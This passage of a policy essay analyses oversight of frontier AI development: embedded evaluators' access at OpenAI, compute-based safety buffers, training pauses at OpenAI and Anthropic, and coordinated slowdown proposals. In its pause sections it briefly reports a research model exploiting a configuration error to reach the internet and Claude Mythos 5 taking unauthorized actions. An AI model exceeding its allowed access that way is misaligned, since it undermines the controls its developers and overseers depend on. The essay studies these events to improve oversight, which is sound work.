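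METR's assignment comes closest to continuous testing, because METR follows one training run through its checkpoints and checks the company's monitors against what the model did. METR chooses what to investigate within the agreed run and resources. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

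OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot with Transluce much more restrictive. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access, starting in early December. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI turned down.

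The most serious restriction is that Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. The public will learn only about released models, although unreleased ones are the reason for having evaluators inside the company.

Apollo has more time, with six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI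 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Evaluators who work on site can still be slow to report publicly. In November, METR published its view of the risks from models that Anthropic had in use on 15 July, 113 days earlier. At double the old pace of progress, effective compute grows about 9x in that time, which exceeds a 6x buffer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it makes public information even more out of date. Embedded evaluators can warn a company much sooner than they can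 warn anyone else, so their value as an alarm depends on whether the company's leaders have to respond to private warnings.

### Which parts of periodic testing continuous checks can replace

Companies can use light automatic checks to decide when to start a full round of testing. Suppose a company checks a model at every 1.2x increase in effective compute and starts a month-long full round as soon as a check reaches the alert threshold. If progress runs at double the old pace, the effective compute of a model just below the threshold grows 1.2x before the next check and 1.81x during the full round, or 2.2x in total. The total is 7.2x for a company that tests at every 4x. With the frequent checks, a 6x buffer would hold until progress reached about 5.4 times the old pace, rather than 1.37 times.

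This works only if the light check measures the model accurately. When progress runs at double the old pace, the whole buffer is gone if weak elicitation leads the company to underestimate the model's effective compute by a factor of 2.8. Errors of that size are quite likely, since many single enhancements are worth more than 5x. The company would need to correct its light checks against the results of each full round.

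Continuous checks can also replace repeat rounds of testing on models that have barely changed, which frees evaluators to test models that have changed more. Monitoring should become the main source of evidence about misconduct by a model inside the company, with tests as supporting evidence. OpenAI's long-running model passed its tests but failed in use, and those failures then led to better tests.

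Light checks can't replace expert red-teaming, trials with human participants or a serious effort at elicitation. These methods show what a model could do in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm, but a company can't run them every day. It should therefore set a deadline for the next full round of testing, even if every light check has been reassuring, because a check with a blind spot will keep missing the same danger however often the company runs it.

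## Slowing development so that testing keeps up

If a company can't test faster, it can slow development instead. The simplest way is a hold, in which the company stops improving a model when a round of tests begins and resumes once it has acted on the results.

### What a hold does to the buffer

In the buffer rule, a hold sets G, the growth during testing, to 1, so the buffer has to cover only the growth between rounds and the gain from later enhancements. If test rounds are 4x apart, a 6x buffer leaves 1.5x for enhancements at any pace of progress. Without a hold, the same buffer fails when progress reaches 1.37 times the old pace of 35x a year, even with no later enhancements.

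The drawback is the time the company spends waiting. The figures in the table are for a company that tests at every 4x increase in effective compute and takes a month for each round.

| Pace of progress outside holds | Growth to the end of testing, no hold | Growth with a hold | Share of time on hold | Overall pace with holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 5.4x | 4x | 18% | 0.8 times the old pace |
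| Twice as fast | 7.2x | 4x | 30% | 1.4 times |
| Three times as fast | 9.7x | 4x | 39% | 1.8 times |
| Ten times as fast | 77x | 4x | 68% | 3.2 times |

A fixed one-month hold after each 4x of growth limits a model's growth to 4x a month, or about 4.7 times the old pace, however fast research becomes. The hold has little effect on a company until progress becomes very fast.

Pausing development works only if the company measures the interval between rounds of testing in effective compute. If it starts a round every six months and pauses for one of those months, a model developing at twice the old pace still grows 19x in effective compute during the other five. The pause has to stop fine-tuning and the addition of new tools as well as the main training run.

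### Promises to pause

Under the early frameworks, Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, a company would consider pausing development only after a test had shown warning signs, so the safety buffer had to cover any growth in the model's capabilities during the test. The pause was meant to give the company time to finish its safeguards, which could take far longer than a month of testing.

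The milder option in Anthropic's 2025 policy was to allow less than 4x further training for a model that had tested just below a threshold. If the company allowed 2x, a model growing at double the old pace would grow 3.6x by the end of the next round of tests, well within a 6x buffer. This requires no pause, but the company has to recognise that the model is close to the threshold.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its binding commitment to halt development, according to Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own*. Under the rewritten policy, whether Anthropic delays development depends partly on its position relative to competitors. That condition is hard to meet in a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more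 than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

OpenAI has a stronger rule for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In practice this means stopping any work that the safeguards don't yet cover. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

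### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first paused work immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

Test results prompted the next hold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) explains that after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company therefore paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it).

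On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested its research environments for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra workloads that needed more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued, partly so that OpenAI could gather evidence about how the models behaved before starting the largest run.

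At double the old pace, two weeks of growth is only about 1.3x, so the short pause did little for the buffer by itself. The hold on the largest run could matter much more because OpenAI tied it to evidence instead of a date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) confirms that the company gave no date for resuming. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought this was the right approach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

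These holds also show that a pause can interfere with testing. Evaluators need to run a model with tools to find out what it can do, and OpenAI's security rules applied to evaluations as well as training. A company that stopped all work on its models would learn nothing new about them during the pause. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it was already planning a broad release that would give only a limited group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities, as Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Later that month, another of its models, a research model, exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI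 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. By then it had barred internet access for frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports.

OpenAI had already begun to isolate its riskier work from the internet in August. The September incident suggests that it either missed some systems or trusted the new controls too early. A hold that lasts until the safeguards are ready works only if the company can judge when they are ready, and OpenAI had good reason to want them to be ready soon.

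### Anthropic's pause and delay

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July 2026, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models train. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet.

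In November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees off pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, which advance model capabilities.

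Anthropic's second measure was to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for a law that would include a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The wait keeps a new model from helping to build its successor before anyone has measured what it can do. Fourteen days is enough for the AI Security Institute's standard automated test, but not for full expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time for all three and some time to act on the results.

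A waiting period doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the model, though. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also let the government block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

### How little the delay moves the date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both measures (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). In the group's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

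The delay has so little effect in the model because research doesn't stop. Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, and they can use the chips reserved for the big run for experiments. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have found. If software improves 10x a year, which is Ho's central estimate, six weeks of research makes the January run 1.3 times as efficient as the November run would have been.

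The waiting period has a larger effect in the model if the company keeps applying it as AI takes over more research. The table gives the group's median estimates, which the group considers highly uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to an AI that matches top human AI researchers | Delay to an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

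The longer estimates assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude remain after AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay if research stopped during each one, but the delay is shorter because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

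Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, so Anthropic's proposals fall well short of what Amodei, its chief executive, hoped for.

But a delay can help testing even if it barely changes when a model crosses a capability threshold, because the safety buffer depends on testing before capabilities grow further. Suppose a model would cross the threshold on 1 June without a delay and on 4 June with one. If evaluators use the six-week delay to finish a month-long round of tests on the current model, the company has two weeks to act on the results before it starts the next training run. Without the delay, the tests would overlap with that run,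 and the results might arrive after the new model had surpassed the old one.

Anthropic hasn't presented its delay as time for testing, and the delay helps only if evaluators get to use it. Algorithmic research also continues during the delay, which makes the next model more advanced. If that model was going to be 4x more advanced than the last one tested, six more weeks of research would make it 5.2x more advanced. The company would then need to test partway through the training run or start with a smaller run.

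### Common limits

A company that slows down alone can fall behind its competitors, so several proposals call for developers to slow down together. The simplest to describe is a rolling limit on training size with a fixed testing period. For example, frontier companies could all agree not to train with more than 4 times the computation used for the largest fully tested model. When they reach that limit, they would test for two months, and then the limit would rise by another factor of 4.

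Under a rolling limit, each company would know in advance when it had to stop and for how long. Evaluators would have a guaranteed period for their work, and no company could gain by cutting its tests short. But a limit on computation doesn't account for better software. If software improves 10x a year, it improves about 1.5x during the two months of testing, so a permitted 4x increase in computation becomes about a 6x increase in effective compute. That would use up a 6x buffer before counting any progress during the training run. The limit therefore has to rise in smaller steps or be measured in effective compute.

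OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that would cover better algorithms. It would use perplexity, a measure calculated from a model's loss, alongside other measurements. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but think other kinds of limit would work better.

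A company could cheat the limit by raising a model's perplexity without making it much less capable. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could remain very capable without the letter Z, but if it gave that letter no chance of appearing, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice something so crude, but a company might find subtler tricks, or change its training method in ways that make perplexity hard to compare. The limit would also leave out post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

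Another problem is that companies would still have a reason to look for better algorithms during the limit, and could use them all at once when it was lifted, or sooner if one company broke the agreement. A thief could also pass the unused methods to a developer outside the agreement. If software improves 10x a year, six months of unused improvements would amount to about 3.2x. A company that then also made its training run 4 times as large would advance 12.6x in one step, more than twice the old 6x buffer.

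The obvious response is to lift the limit gradually. If companies could advance only 4x in effective compute before the next tests, they would need two steps to use up that 12.6x, with a full round of tests in between. Larsen and colleagues also argue that stored progress makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to restrict the search for better algorithms too, so that less progress builds up. The AI Futures Project favours capping the computation companies use for AI research, which would also address the reason a six-week training delay achieves so little.

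### The employees' letter and the problem of rivals

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for the means to slow automated AI research. They didn't call for an immediate pause, but argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen security and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues for preparing early because companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down may find that they can't coordinate, or can do so only by much worse means.

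OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", and within about three weeks it had disclosed its own slowdown. Some critics suspected that supporters of such measures wanted to keep out competitors or advertise how powerful their products were. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that every signatory he knows is sincere. He can speak only for those people, and an employee's sincerity doesn't show what the employer wants. But a proposal to slow down can be right even if some of its supporters would profit from it.

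The harder objection to a slowdown is that rivals would carry on. When Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argued that companies were unlikely to accept a new institution if it made them share data and possibly give up competitive advantages. A company that paused alone might let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei partly shares this concern. He opposes stopping development altogether because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he notes that some coordination between companies raises legal problems that only governments can solve.

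*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* counters that a lone pause could also change what others do. After Anthropic held back Mythos, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic had delayed a release and not its research, and calling for an institute is much less than slowing development. Lifland also thinks Amodei expects too much from American companies alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

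Any agreement between rivals needs a way to check that they are keeping to it. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying promises to slow down, partly because a large training run is hard to hide from someone inside the company. The evaluators would need to see the tests, which models staff use for research, and how much computation each project gets. Anthropic's evaluators may already have enough access to check a 14-day wait. Transluce's access at OpenAI is more restricted, so a competitor would have much less reason to believe that a pause there was real.
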